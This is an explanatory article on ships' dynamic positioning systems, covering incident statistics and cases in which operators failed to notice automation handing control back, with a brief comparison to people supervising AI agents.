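# When automation hands control back to people: dynamic positioning incidents at sea and the takeover of AI agents

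## What is dynamic positioning, and what happens when it hands control back?

Dynamic positioning (DP) automatically controls a vessel's position and heading with its own thrusters and propellers, so it can stay in one place without anchors or mooring lines. An officer on the bridge, the DP operator, sets up the system, monitors it and overrides it if necessary. On a drilling rig, this can mean monitoring the same position for three months. In *Sensemaking in high-risk situations*, Hurlen, Skjerve and Bye report that one operator on such a posting had nothing to do but monitor, apart from dealing with alarms from the wind sensors, one of which was always in the lee of the structure. Another told them that "99% of the time, nothing happens", and that a crisis leaves between seconds and minutes to decide what to do. They spoke to only a handful of operators and trainers, alongside group discussions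 with 100 captains, so these first-hand accounts do not show how common the experience is.

Crews held vessels in position by hand before computers did it. In 1961 the drillship CUSS 1 drilled in 3,500 metres of water off Guadalupe Island, Mexico. Its crew kept it within a 180-metre radius by steering four propellers, using radar and sonar ranges. Later that year Shell launched the Eureka, which had an analogue controller to do the steering. DP has since become the primary means of station keeping on the U.S. Outer Continental Shelf, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019). Drilling rigs, supply ships, diving vessels, cable layers and accommodation vessels depend on it.

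### The control loop

A ship moves in six ways. DP controls the three in the horizontal plane: surge (ahead and astern), sway (side to side) and yaw (turning the bow). It has to measure the other three (roll, pitch and heave) but does not control them.

The loop begins with position reference systems, which measure where the vessel is. Satellite receivers give its absolute position on the earth's surface. In acoustic systems, a transducer in the hull sends a pulse to a transponder on the seabed, and the delay and direction of the reply give the vessel's position relative to the transponder. Lasers and microwave radars measure the range and bearing to a target on a nearby platform or ship, which gives the vessel's position relative to that target. Other sensors measure heading (gyrocompasses), wind, and the ship's roll and pitch. The system uses the roll and pitch readings to correct for the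 satellite antenna swinging on its mast, which would otherwise look like the ship changing position.

The computer does not simply steer by these readings, which are noisy and sometimes missing. It holds a mathematical model of the vessel, with its mass, its drag in wind and water and the location of each thruster, and uses the model to predict where the vessel should be a moment from now. Then it corrects the prediction by part of the difference from what the references measure:

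new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model puts the vessel 0.4 metres east of its set point and the references put it 1.4 metres east. With K at 0.2, the new estimate is 0.6 metres east. A low K keeps the thrusters from responding to every wave and signal fluctuation. A full DP system corrects position, heading and speed together, using a method called Kalman filtering. If it loses all its references, the system can keep controlling the vessel for a while using the model alone.

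When several references are in use, the software combines them by giving the least noisy the most weight. It measures the noise in each reference's data by calculating a variance, according to the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA, 2023), the trade body that collects DP incident reports. But a reference with little noise can still be wrong. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04-23* (2024) describes a diving vessel in about 25 metres of water that was using two satellite and two acoustic references at equal weight when both acoustic ones began to drift. The operator deselected one satellite reference to recalibrate it. With equal weights, that alone would raise the acoustic share of the position estimate from a half to two thirds. The vessel drove off towards the false position and moved 40 metres off position over the next 40 minutes, while the crew recalibrated every reference.

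Next the computer works out the forces on the hull. It calculates the wind's force from the wind sensors, so it can counter a gust before the ship moves. It can't measure current or waves directly, so it infers the remaining force from the vessel's recent behaviour and labels it "current", whatever the cause. Even the pull of a tow wire on the stern is labelled this way. OCIMF's *Dynamic Positioning Assurance Framework* (2016), guidance from the oil companies' marine forum, describes how the system can then thrust against the wire to return to its set point, using all the power on board if necessary, until the wire breaks, the machinery fails or the ship loses stability.

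The controller uses the position error and estimated force to compute a demand on each of the three axes. In outline, the demand has three parts: one grows with the distance from the set point, one opposes the vessel's motion, and one cancels wind and "current". An allocation routine divides the total among the thrusters, setting how hard each one pushes and, if it can swivel, in which direction. Feedback from the thrusters then goes into the model, and the cycle repeats.

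Bogachenko and Pipchenko, in *Monitoring and Identification of DP Operators Behavioural Traits and Common Errors*, count the operator as one of seven components of a DP system, along with thrusters, power, controller, console, sensors and position references. While the vessel holds position, the control loop runs without the operator. The operator decides beforehand which references to select, where to set the warning limits, what heading to take and which mode to use, and then monitors the system. The operators whom Hurlen and colleagues interviewed ranked the vessel's position and the state of the references, thrusters and power supply as the most critical things to watch. OCIMF recommends two operators on the bridge at all times.

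### Modes

A mode is a setting that decides what the automation controls and how it responds to the same input. Most DP vessels have these:

| Mode | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic position keeping | Controls surge, sway and yaw | Chooses the position and heading |
| Mixed control | Controls one or two of the three axes | Controls the rest by joystick |
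| DP joystick | Divides the joystick command among the thrusters; can hold the heading | Sets the direction and amount of thrust |
| Independent joystick | The same, on a separate system with its own power supply | The same |
| Manual levers | Nothing | Controls each thruster separately |
| Standby | Runs, but sends no commands | Must select another form of control |

Manufacturers add modes for particular jobs. On its web page *Dynamic Positioning Control Systems*, Kongsberg, the most common supplier, lists an Auto Track mode that steers the vessel along a line of waypoints. Other modes follow a moving target or let the vessel swing with the weather.

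The industry's documents differ on how to classify the mixed state, in which some axes are under automatic control and others are not. IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017), from the United Nations' shipping agency, count an operation as DP if the system controls at least two of the three axes automatically. OCIMF considers a vessel no longer in auto DP if even one axis is out of automatic. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01-24* (2024) goes further and classes a vessel with surge deselected as under manual control, with an operator needed at the controls throughout.

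IMCA was commenting on a collision. A vessel transferring cargo at a North Sea platform had instructions to wait nearby, slightly upwind, for about an hour. Its operator took surge out of automatic and held that axis with the joystick, which meant actively controlling it instead of monitoring the system. The weather worsened, and the operator turned the bow into it. When the vessel was about 20 metres from the platform, the wind and sea rose too quickly for the operator to counter with the joystick and pushed the vessel into the platform.

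### Equipment classes

IMO sorts DP vessels into three classes by what a single fault can do to them.

In class 1, a single fault may cause a loss of position. In class 2, no single fault in an active component, such as a generator, thruster or switchboard, should cause one. Class 3 extends this to components that normally never fail and to the loss of everything in any one compartment through fire or flooding. Class 1 vessels need two independent position references and the higher classes need three, and the references should not all work on the same principle. Class 2 requires two control computers, and class 3 adds a backup in a separate room that a person has to switch to by hand. In both higher classes, the software also runs a continuous "consequence analysis", which calculates whether the thrusters left after the worst single failure could still hold the vessel in the present weather,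 and raises an alarm if they could not.

For classes 2 and 3, IMO also treats a single inadvertent act by a person as a single fault if the act is reasonably probable. It asks designers to arrange the operator's panel so that no single inadvertent act there can lead to a loss of position. This covers pressing a button by accident, but not pressing it deliberately after misjudging the situation, as the operator did on the diving vessel with the drifting acoustics.

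IMO also wants spare components to come into use without any action by the operator, so no single fault should require a takeover in a class 2 or 3 vessel that works as designed. The cases left for the operator are several faults at once, weather beyond the vessel's limits, and weaknesses that the designers' analysis missed. IMCA describes a five-year-old vessel with such a weakness. It lost power in one of its two supposedly independent halves after a mistake in changing a fuel filter. It then lost control of all propulsion, because the control power for both halves came from the side that had failed. The vessel had passed its annual DP trials less than three weeks before.

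### Losing position

The IMO defines a vessel as having lost position or heading when it is outside the limits set for the activity in progress, so a drift of a few metres can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. *Operational criteria for DP-operated facilities*, a study for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, compares a drilling rig with a gangway between a floating hotel and a production vessel. The limiting factor for the rig was spare thrust against the weather, while for the gangway it was precision, because ordinary waves can move the two ends too far apart.

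In a drive-off, the vessel's own thrusters push it away because of a false position, a wrong command or a thruster stuck at high power. In a drift-off, too little thrust remains to resist wind, waves and current. In one example from IMCA's 2024 bulletin, an engineer disconnected a faulty generator, but a frozen signal still showed it as connected, so the power management system kept trying to shift load onto it. The electrical frequency fell until every thruster cut its output to zero. The episode lasted about three minutes, took the vessel more than 75 metres off position and forced an emergency disconnect from the well. In a force-off, the machinery works properly, but the environment or the pull of the work itself overcomes it. The North Sea collision is labelled a force-off, although in that case a person was applying too little thrust by hand.

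An umbilical, a bundle of hoses and cables that carries breathing gas, heat and speech, connects a diver to the ship. A drive-off can drag the diver or the diving bell from the worksite, or snag the umbilical on a structure, while the thrusters are running hard. A drift-off can do the same, but usually more slowly. Diving vessels are meant to lose position slowly enough for the crew to recover the divers.

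A tanker loading oil offshore typically lies a short distance behind a floating production vessel, connected to it by a hose. The tanker can drive ahead and hit the vessel, or it can drift or be forced back, which may break the hose and spill oil. Collisions can be catastrophic. Bogachenko and Pipchenko cite the supply vessel that struck the Mumbai High North platform in 2005, where the fire killed 22 people.

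A long pipe called a riser connects a drilling rig to the wellhead below. As the rig moves away from the well, the riser leans, and beyond a certain angle equipment breaks. The crew must seal the well and disconnect the rig before that happens, and they may have only a minute or so. A drive-off leaves them less time than a drift-off in moderate weather.

### How a person ends up in control

Control can pass to the operator in three ways, and they leave the operator knowing very different amounts.

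In a deliberate takeover, the operator chooses when to leave automatic control and has a reason for doing so, right or wrong. Some takeovers are routine. For example, OCIMF advises against full automatic DP for towing and anchor handling, where the wire would mislead the system. Others are emergency decisions, and in several of the incidents that Hurlen and colleagues reviewed, the operators found it hard to judge when switching to manual control was best.

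In an announced handback, the automation stops controlling something and an alarm alerts the operator. The operator knows that control has passed to them, but did not choose when and may not know why.

An operator can also fail to notice a handback. IMCA describes a case on a vessel laying cable in a wind farm, where someone on the navigation bridge accidentally activated a manual override and took six thrusters out of DP control. Without forward thrust to balance it, the tension in the cable pulled the vessel about 15 metres astern and damaged about 36 metres of cable before the crew had returned the thrusters to DP one at a time. The override button had been added in a recent upgrade.

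Even when an alarm announces a handback, operators may not take over. A simulator trainer told Hurlen and colleagues about experienced operators who noticed and acknowledged an alert that the DP model was corrupt and that manual operation was required. The alert then disappeared, the screen looked normal again, and they carried on as though DP were working while the vessel drifted.

### Why handing back is hard: the theory

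Bainbridge (1983) made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation*, before most of today's DP vessels were built. Writing about industrial process control, she argued that automation can expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in her sense as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, then leave people whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator still has to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. People monitor badly. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires practised skill and knowledge of the current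 state of the process, and long monitoring provides neither. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't include a test of its own, but its argument fits DP closely. In *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, Captain Glenn Fiander similarly argues that modern systems are so reliable that operators seldom deal with major problems and may be less ready for them. Redundancy adds to this difficulty, because the better the equipment copes with ordinary faults, the more unusual the remaining faults are.

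In the 1990s Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied airline pilots and used the term automation surprise for situations in which automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The problem begins before the surprise, when what the crew think they have set the system to do differs from what it is actually set to do. A common result is mode error, an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the one engaged. In several of the ship cases described by Hurlen and colleagues, the operators may well have known which mode they were in but were surprised by how the vessel behaved as it changed from one mode to another. The clear display of the active mode that IMO requires helps with confusion about modes, but much less with unexpected behaviour during a mode change.

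The third idea is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has lost it while automation did the work is out of the loop. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the problem to passively receiving an answer. The experiment took place in a laboratory and did not involve a ship, but the DP operator who spoke of slipping into a "rest modus", observing without being properly alert, described something very similar.

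An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with limited human direction. The comparison with DP rests on a shared division of labour, in which the agent does the work and a person watches and is expected to step in if it goes wrong. *AI and the ironies of automation* also examines this division, drawing on Bainbridge.

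## How often do vessels lose position, and how often is the operator the cause?

Figures on lost position usually come from IMCA's confidential reporting scheme for DP vessels, which began in 1990, according to IMCA (2019). After an event, the crew fill in a form and send it to the company that operates the vessel, which should forward it to IMCA. IMCA staff remove anything that would identify the vessel or client, then publish selected cases in bulletins and the totals in an annual review. IMCA does not use the reports to assign blame. The scheme depends on companies forwarding their crews' reports, as IMCA (2018) acknowledged.

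### What IMCA counts

IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025) sorts events into three grades:

- A DP incident is a major failure, or an environmental or human factor, that results in a loss of DP capability. Examples are a blackout that leads to a loss of position, and a faulty thruster that pushes the vessel away.
- An undesired event costs the vessel its redundancy or compromises its DP capability. In a partial blackout, for instance, the vessel may hold position with nothing in reserve.
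- An observation does neither, but the crew think others should hear of it. Mislabelled circuit breakers would qualify, as would an alarm with the wrong description that confuses people for a moment.

Only the first grade covers lost position, and IMCA's wording for it varies. The form refers to a loss of DP capability, while IMCA's *DP Conference Report 2025* (2025) describes incidents as losses of position or heading. These are usually the same events, but a crew that lost the DP computers in calm water and held the ship in place with the independent joystick would have lost DP capability without losing position.

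The conference report gives the full split for 2024. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) gives a part-year split for 2025, and *Energy companies respond to vessel incidents and DP failures*, an article from the maritime trade publisher Riviera, gives one for 2019.

| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025, to 18 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 19 | 59 | 67 |
| Undesired events | 75 | 115 | 119 |
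| Observations | 31 | 43 | 40 |
| All reports | 125 | 217 | 227 |
| Incidents as a share of reports | 15% | 27% | 30% |

(The three grades for 2025 add up to 226, one short of IMCA's total.)

The final total for 2025 was 260 reports from 177 vessels, according to IMCA's *Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee* (2026). If the share of incidents stayed the same to the end of the year, about 77 of those reports concerned a loss of position or of DP capability.

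### From a count to a rate

Calculating how often vessels lose position requires a denominator, ideally the hours they spent in DP. IMCA asks on its form how far the vessel moved, how long the event lasted and how long the crew took to regain control, but not how many hours the vessel had worked in DP that year.

Assumptions about the missing hours can change the estimated incident rate tenfold. The 2024 reports came from 169 vessels. If each had spent 3,500 hours in DP that year, an illustrative figure, their 59 incidents would come to about one per 10,000 hours. But this sample leaves out every vessel that had nothing to report. If the whole fleet were ten times as large, worked the same hours per vessel and had no other incidents, the rate would be one per 100,000 hours. Incidents that companies did not report would raise the rate, but nobody outside those companies can know by how much.

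Two published rates can therefore differ by a factor of ten even when the vessels are equally safe. To compare them, a reader needs to know whether each rate counts all reports or only incidents, and whether the hours are those of the vessels that reported or of the whole fleet.

At the higher of these illustrative rates, an operator who stood 1,500 hours of DP watch a year would experience a loss of position only about once every seven years. At the lower rate, most operators would finish a career without one.

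### Are vessels losing position more often?

At its 2022 conference, IMCA reported that DP incidents had reached 31% of all reports in 2021 and took this as a sign that the industry was "becoming less safe", according to Riviera's *Data on DP incidents suggests industry becoming less safe*. The share fell in 2022 but rose again in 2023, and IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2024) called the rise since 2019 "a concerning trend". In January 2025, IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (2025) said the share appeared to be falling. By December 2025 it had risen from 27% to 30%, but with about 220 reports, chance could easily produce a change of that size.

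The difference between 2019 and 2024 is too big to dismiss in that way. If every grade had grown in proportion to the total, there would have been about 33 incidents in 2024, but there were 59. Vessels may have lost position more often. It is also possible that crews began to grade similar events more severely, or that the companies that joined the scheme in those years tended to report serious events and leave out minor ones. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In its *DP station keeping review* (2020), IMCA warned that the reports do not support authoritative statistical conclusions about the safety of DP operations, though it thought that trends or patterns might emerge over time. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim it made two years later.

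Participation in IMCA's reporting scheme has changed a great deal. In 2018 IMCA received 147 reports from 100 vessels, up 50% and 33% respectively from the year before. Riviera's *A busy year on the DP front* presents the increase as a welcome sign that more of the industry was willing to share its data. It describes the 2018 reports as coming from IMCA members, but by 2025 non-members were submitting a fifth of the total.

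The end of 2025 shows how much the count depends on when companies file their reports. IMCA's *Minutes of a meeting of Marine DP Committee* (2025) put the total at 218 on 4 December and noted a reminder to all vessel owners of their commitment to submit events. Another 42 reports arrived by the end of the month, more than twice as many as the earlier pace would have produced. The reminder may have prompted them, or companies may always clear their backlog in December. Both explanations seem more likely than a sudden run of failures at sea.

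Some of the recent change is probably real. IMCA found external factors in 21% of incidents in 2025, which made them the second most common contributor. Most of these cases involved satellite positioning and were due to spoofing (the transmission of false signals), faults in the correction service, or scintillation (disturbance of the signals in the upper atmosphere). The committee had also noted jamming in the eastern Mediterranean and the Caribbean. A vessel can therefore lose position more often than it did five years ago with the same equipment and an equally competent crew. Because the shares add up to 100%, more jamming would also lower the human share of incidents even if no operator had improved.

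Comparisons over longer periods are even weaker. For 2001, IMCA divided its reports into two grades of position loss and a category of lost-time incidents, so the 21 serious incidents that year and the 59 in 2024 measure different things. The categories of cause have changed too. IMCA's *DP station keeping reporting scheme* (2026) introduces a new list of main causes, matched to the chapters of a vessel's failure analysis. "Computer" and "position references", both main causes until 2025, no longer appear in that form.

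### Main causes and the causes behind them

IMCA asks for a main cause and an underlying cause (called the secondary cause until 2026) for each event. In IMCA's own example, one of a vessel's thrusters stops because a power module in its drive has failed. The main cause is the thruster, because losing it reduced the vessel's redundancy, and the underlying cause is electrical.

This arrangement keeps the human share of main causes low. Of the 222 main causes in the 2025 count to mid-December, 60 were thrusters or propulsion, 44 power, 33 computers and 30 position references. Only 12 were human, or 5%. Of the 190 secondary causes, 35 were human, or 18%, second only to electrical faults. An event can have a human cause on both lists, so the number of reports with a human cause is between 35 and 47 of the 227, or 15% to 21%.

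Human factors made up a similar share of secondary causes in earlier years, at 23% in 2018 and, according to IMCA (2024), 18% in 2023. By this measure, about one event in five starts with something a person did or failed to do.

These figures cover all three grades of event, but human factors rank higher when only losses of position are counted. In the 2021 data, they were the most common trigger for incidents. Of the events IMCA attributed to human factors, 74% ended in an incident, compared with 31% of all events. At the 2025 conference, IMCA again named human factors as the largest contributor to losses of position, although electrical and mechanical faults ranked above them in its list of triggers for all events in 2024.

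Redundancy partly explains this. When a thruster or generator fails on a class 2 vessel, the remaining machinery should hold position, and the crew report an undesired event. Redundant machinery gives less protection against an operator's mistake, because a single command can affect every thruster. Riviera's *Are barriers effective for 'loss of automatic DP control'* interprets the 2020 data in a similar way. If the barriers against a type of failure work, incidents of that type should be few compared with lesser events. In 2020 the ratio of incidents to lesser events was high for three main causes: the environment, human factors and position references. These causes accounted for 17 events, and in 13 of those events the secondary cause was human or the investigation reached no conclusion.

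But the 74% almost certainly overstates how dangerous a human error is. A failed generator sets off alarms, needs a repair and leaves a record. An operator who presses the wrong button and then corrects the mistake may have nothing to record, and perhaps a reason not to report it. If crews report machinery faults whether or not the vessel moved, but report mistakes mainly when it did, mistakes will seem far more likely to cause a loss of position than they are.

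IMCA further divides human causes into four kinds of error. In a sensory error, a person has trouble telling controls, colours or labels apart. In a memory error, they forget a setting or a step in a checklist. A decision error follows a clear choice to operate in a particular way, and in an action error, a person selects the wrong control or function. Decision and action errors each made up 38% of the 2024 total, memory errors 15% and sensory errors 9%. The proportions were similar in 2021. By these definitions, the operator on the diving vessel who deselected a good satellite reference while the acoustic ones drifted made a decision error, and whoever pressed the override on the cable layer made an action error. IMCA suggested that decision and action errors made up such a high share because the documents meant to guide operators' decisions were badly written, misread, unused or ignored.

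According to the conference report, IMCA found human factors involved in more than half of the 119 undesired events in 2024, which does not fit the report's other figures. At most 47 reports of any grade that year had a human cause on either list, so a tally like the one for 2025 could not produce that result. IMCA was presumably counting any human contribution it could find in the crews' accounts, which is a much looser test than choosing a cause from a menu.

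### Who counts as the operator?

The two estimates of operator error that differ most come from the same review. IMCA's *Station keeping incidents reported for 2001* (2003) lists the operator as the primary cause of 3 of the 21 serious incidents, or 14%. It adds that a case could be made for operator error as a major part of up to 86% of them, which would be 18 of the 21. The second figure is higher because it counts anyone involved as an operator, from the designer to the DP operator on the bridge.

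Under that definition, almost everything counts as human error. Computers were one of the leading causes in 2001, which IMCA attributed partly to too little testing, commissioning and quality assurance of integrated systems. Because somebody decided how much testing to do, a software fault that gets through is human error under this definition, but a computer failure under the other way of counting. Either way, the officer who has to deal with it at sea may have done nothing wrong.

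The supply vessel Sjoborg struck the Statfjord A platform off Norway in June 2019. A thruster failed, the vessel lost DP, the other thrusters could not hold it and the weather pushed it into the platform, where it damaged a lifeboat. IMCA would presumably list the main cause as thrusters, but that category leaves out much of what happened. Helge Såtendal of Equinor, the oil company that runs the platform, told a conference in 2020 that the vessel was on the weather side of the platform and that the safety system designed to prevent blackouts gave no alarm before the thruster failed. An alarm then would have given the crew time to stop the operation. Meanwhile, they were inundated with alarms from other systems, and the vessel had logged 116 prediction alarms in the previous three weeks. Såtendal's proposed remedies were mostly for designers and shipyards: better failure analysis, properly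 set alarm points, clearer messages and a stronger role for whoever integrates the DP system during commissioning.

Luck also affects the grading. IMCA compared two fuel filter changes, a month apart, on vessels running with both halves of their power system connected. Communication and planning were inadequate both times. The first change went well, and the crew reported it as an observation, but the second caused a blackout and counted as an undesired event.

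The marine insurer North and IMCA learn of different events, which may explain why North has stated that technical faults are rarely to blame while IMCA often lists them as main causes. An insurer mostly learns of an event when someone makes a claim, whereas nearly three quarters of IMCA's 2024 reports describe vessels that kept both position and heading. If a generator fails and redundant equipment keeps the vessel in place, the failure is counted among IMCA's technical causes but never reaches an insurer. North's cases are therefore likely to include fewer technical faults.

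Investigators can avoid choosing a single cause by examining each incident in detail, as Dong, Vinnem and Utne did in 2017 for nine incidents during offshore loading in Norwegian waters between 2000 and 2015. They found that most combined technical, human and organisational failures. Nine incidents from one kind of work can't give a rate, and a tanker lying close behind a production vessel has less room for error than many other DP vessels. Still, their finding helps explain IMCA's figures. If most losses of position require a fault, a person who misjudges it and an organisation that prepared neither the equipment nor the person well enough, then 14% and 86% can both fairly describe the same 21 incidents.

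Labels such as "human" and "action error" also don't show what the person did. NOPSEMA (2021), Australia's offshore safety regulator, went through the written descriptions in IMCA's 2000–2016 data to find losses of position that followed an accidental change of mode.

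## Why do operators fail to notice that the automation has been switched off?

Regulators in Britain, Australia and the United States had already written up three incidents in which somebody accidentally switched off some or all of the automatic control. In one, the operator corrected the mistake within about a minute. In another, the crew took six minutes to find out what had happened, and by then they had disconnected their rig from its well. NOPSEMA's *Error tolerance in dynamic positioning systems* (2018) reports that a search found fourteen more such cases, five of them caused by a clipboard or notebook left on the DP console.

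### Six minutes on a drilling rig

The six-minute case happened in 2016 on a semi-submersible drilling rig. A riser connected the rig to its well, and a supply vessel was pumping fuel aboard. *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls* (Hadfield, 2018) gives the fullest account. Hadfield is an inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, which took part remotely in the drilling company's investigation.

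The button that switched the rig from DP to manual levers was on a small panel on the riser management desk, two desks to the left of the DP operator. It had to be pushed twice within two seconds. Someone working at the riser desk probably pressed it without realizing it, by leaning on it, taking notes on top of it or covering it with papers. After that, the thrusters responded only to the manual levers, which nobody was using.

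The crew saw straight away that the rig was moving, and after one minute they alerted the drill floor. After three minutes the rig reached its red limit, 8 metres off location, and the emergency disconnect began. In this sequence the driller raises or lowers the drill pipe so that the cutting rams on the seabed won't close on a thick joint. The rams then cut the pipe, valves close off the well and the bottom of the riser, and the riser unlatches. The riser came free at five minutes. At six minutes the bridge team realised that the rig was in manual mode, and could then control its position.

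The disconnect worked, but recovery can take many days because the crew have to bring the rig back, reconnect it and retrieve the cut pipe from the well before they can drill again. If anyone had noticed in the first two minutes that the rig was no longer in DP mode, reselecting it would probably have kept the rig connected.

### What the crew could see

The crew noticed the loss of position at once, but not the loss of DP. The main message on the DP screen was "THRUSTER NOT READY". This was accurate in a narrow sense, because the DP computer cannot use a thruster that is under lever control. But several faults could produce the same message, and it did not indicate a change of mode. Hadfield allows that the crew may have been able to work out the change from a small indicator somewhere on the crowded screen.

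The clearest sign was the light on the manual button, two desks away. It had come on in place of the light on the DP button next to it, and Hadfield believes the two were the same colour. An operator who glanced across would have seen one button lit, as usual, and would have had to notice that it was the wrong one.

HSE's *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls* (2016), the safety alert that preceded Hadfield's paper, describes the same problem on another drilling rig. When testers using the rig's onboard simulator switched from DP to manual, the DP screen did not clearly show the change. HSE inspectors later found the same weakness, and the same message, in other systems from the manufacturer that had supplied the first rig.

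The operators reasonably responded to that message by looking for a technical fault. As far as anyone on the bridge knew, nobody had touched the mode buttons. Thrusters often fail, and they were the most common main cause in IMCA's 2025 count. So the operator stayed at the DP desk to look for the fault, although that desk no longer controlled the thrusters.

Trying the controls can strengthen an operator's mistaken belief that the DP system has failed. IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Event Bulletin 01/18* (2018) describes a class 2 vessel that was beside an offshore installation, with a water hose connected, when a double press put it into manual. The senior DP operator saw the vessel creeping towards the installation and commanded a move away, which the DP system did not accept. The operator then changed to the DP joystick, but the thrusters did not respond. Only manual control of the thrusters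 stopped the vessel. To someone who believes that DP is on, each rejected command looks like further proof of a breakdown, but a DP system in manual mode rejects these commands even when it is working properly.

The rig's crew also had little time to think. While they looked for the fault, they had to keep the driller informed and arrange for the supply vessel to disconnect its fuel hose. The installation manager came to the bridge as well. A minute after the riser came free, the crew discovered which mode the system was in. By then they had one fewer urgent job to do, though the timing may be a coincidence.

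### The diver who noticed first

The bridge crew on the Australian vessel did not even notice that it was moving. The vessel was supporting divers about 130 metres from an oil and gas facility when its surge control dropped out of automatic. NOPSEMA's *Vessel loss of position while diving* (2016) gives the probable cause as a notepad placed on the side of the console. The surge, sway and yaw buttons were in the left-hand corner, beside the desk space where operators filled in their checklists and logs.

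The vessel drifted more than 40 metres. A diver noticed first, when the umbilical began to tighten, and walked along the seabed with the vessel, following the umbilical and keeping clear of obstacles. When the operator noticed the drift and switched automatic positioning back on, the vessel stopped and held its new position.

Two features of the software hid the drift. Deselecting surge also turned off the position alarms for that axis. The warning rings on the display, which normally show how far the vessel has strayed, began to move with the vessel, so it never appeared to leave them. Both features make sense when an operator deselects surge on purpose, because someone driving the vessel ahead by joystick does not want an alarm for leaving the old position. But when the press was accidental, they removed the signs that would have revealed it. Sway and yaw presumably stayed in automatic,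 so most of the display would have looked normal too.

NOPSEMA's inspectors concluded that the button press would probably not have led to a loss of position if the system had asked for confirmation or sounded an alarm that the operator had to acknowledge. In *Unintentional deselection of a DP control function* (2016), IMCA thought it highly likely that the operator was doing several things at once. It also pointed out that position reference systems can raise their own alarm when a vessel leaves a set limit. Such an alarm should not depend on which axes the DP system is controlling.

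### The alarm that named the mode

The American case came earlier and ended much better. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Drill Down, Issue #7* (2015) describes a drillship in the Gulf of Mexico whose crew had shut in their well after a "kick", an inflow of fluid from the surrounding rock. The crew were still pumping heavy mud to regain control of the well when a technician, with the DP operator's agreement, took a thruster offline for maintenance.

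This set off a series of alarms, which the operator had to silence one at a time. The operator reached across the console and, without checking which button was under their finger, double-pressed "manual" instead of "silence". The two buttons were about 2 centimetres apart, and pressing "manual" twice within five seconds put every thruster into manual control. The system then raised an alarm for manual control of all thrusters. The operator recognised the mistake and reselected DP, and the drillship was back on location within about a minute. It had moved 4 metres and come within 1.5 metres of its yellow limit, the warning level before red.

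| | UK-reported rig | Australian diving vessel | US drillship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause | Someone leaning or papers resting on the manual button | Notepad on the surge button | Operator reaching for "silence" |
| Sign of the change at the DP desk | "THRUSTER NOT READY" | No alarm; warning rings moved with the vessel | Alarm for manual control of all thrusters |
| How the problem came to light | Crew saw the rig moving | Diver felt the umbilical tighten | Operator recognised the alarm |
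| Outcome | Mode discovered at 6 minutes, after disconnection | Drift of over 40 metres | Back on location in about a minute |

Crews recovered sooner when the feedback described the change of mode better. On the drillship, an alarm identified the new mode, so the operator did not have to work out what had happened. The rig's crew received a message about a consequence of the change and drew the wrong conclusion. The diving vessel's operator received no warning.

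Three cases can't prove that the feedback made the difference, because much else differed. The drillship's operator had personally pressed the button seconds before the alarm sounded, so the explanation was obvious. On the rig, someone at another desk probably pressed it. The same alarm might still have puzzled that crew for a while, but it would have ruled out a broken thruster. The drillship's operator could also have silenced the crucial alarm along with all the others.

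Other incidents fit this pattern less well. IMCA's 2018 bulletin describes a supply vessel that went into standby, apparently because a radio handset struck the console. No alarm sounded, but the operator, who had used the radio at 10:18, had the vessel under joystick control by 10:20. IMCA's *Think twice. Press once!* (2026) describes a vessel on which an alarm and a greyed-out mode display showed at once that DP was lost. The vessel still drifted 94.5 metres because the button responsible was out on the bridge wing.

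Crews may not report a silent change of mode that they corrected immediately, so published cases will tend to be those that went badly. A fair test would give many crews the same accidental change of mode in a simulator and vary only the message on the screen. HSE's simulator tests examined the display but did not measure how crews responded to it.

### How common is it?

The operator of the Australian vessel had rated this type of event "Unlikely", meaning that it would take a rare combination of factors. NOPSEMA argued that the fourteen further cases contradict that rating. The number alone does not contradict it, because the cases come from seventeen years of reports from around the world and nobody knows how many hours the vessels worked. The causes are better evidence against the rating, because a notebook on a desk is ordinary and the same vessel had lost position through a similar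 mistake in 2009.

NOPSEMA's count of fourteen is probably also too low. For its 2018 bulletin, IMCA searched its reports for accidental button presses that affected DP control, and found seven events in 2015, two in 2016 and one in 2017. (Hadfield cites the same bulletin for a total of nine, perhaps leaving out a 2016 event that was a misunderstanding of the controls.) IMCA's definition is a little wider, since NOPSEMA counted only losses of position. But if most of the nine events from 2015 and 2016 are among NOPSEMA's fourteen, only about five are left for the previous fifteen years. Accidental presses are unlikely to have become so much more common in 2015. More probably, the earlier reports gave too little detail for a text search to find these cases, or crews did not report them.

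IMCA called the fall from seven events to one encouraging, but numbers this small can fall by chance, and IMCA had already received another report in January 2018.

### Two later cases

In December 2025 IMCA published two more cases, both on class 3 drilling vessels.

IMCA's *Importance of familiarisation and paying attention* (2025) describes a senior DP operator who had joined the vessel that morning and took the DP desk at 09:00. While doing the hourly checks and reading paperwork, the operator put the system into standby without realising, and at some point left the desk for an unrelated task, against the master's standing orders. At 09:42 the operator saw that the station in charge had no position references. No alarm had sounded. In the 3 minutes 52 seconds that DP had been inactive, the vessel had moved 34 metres, at about a tenth of walking pace.

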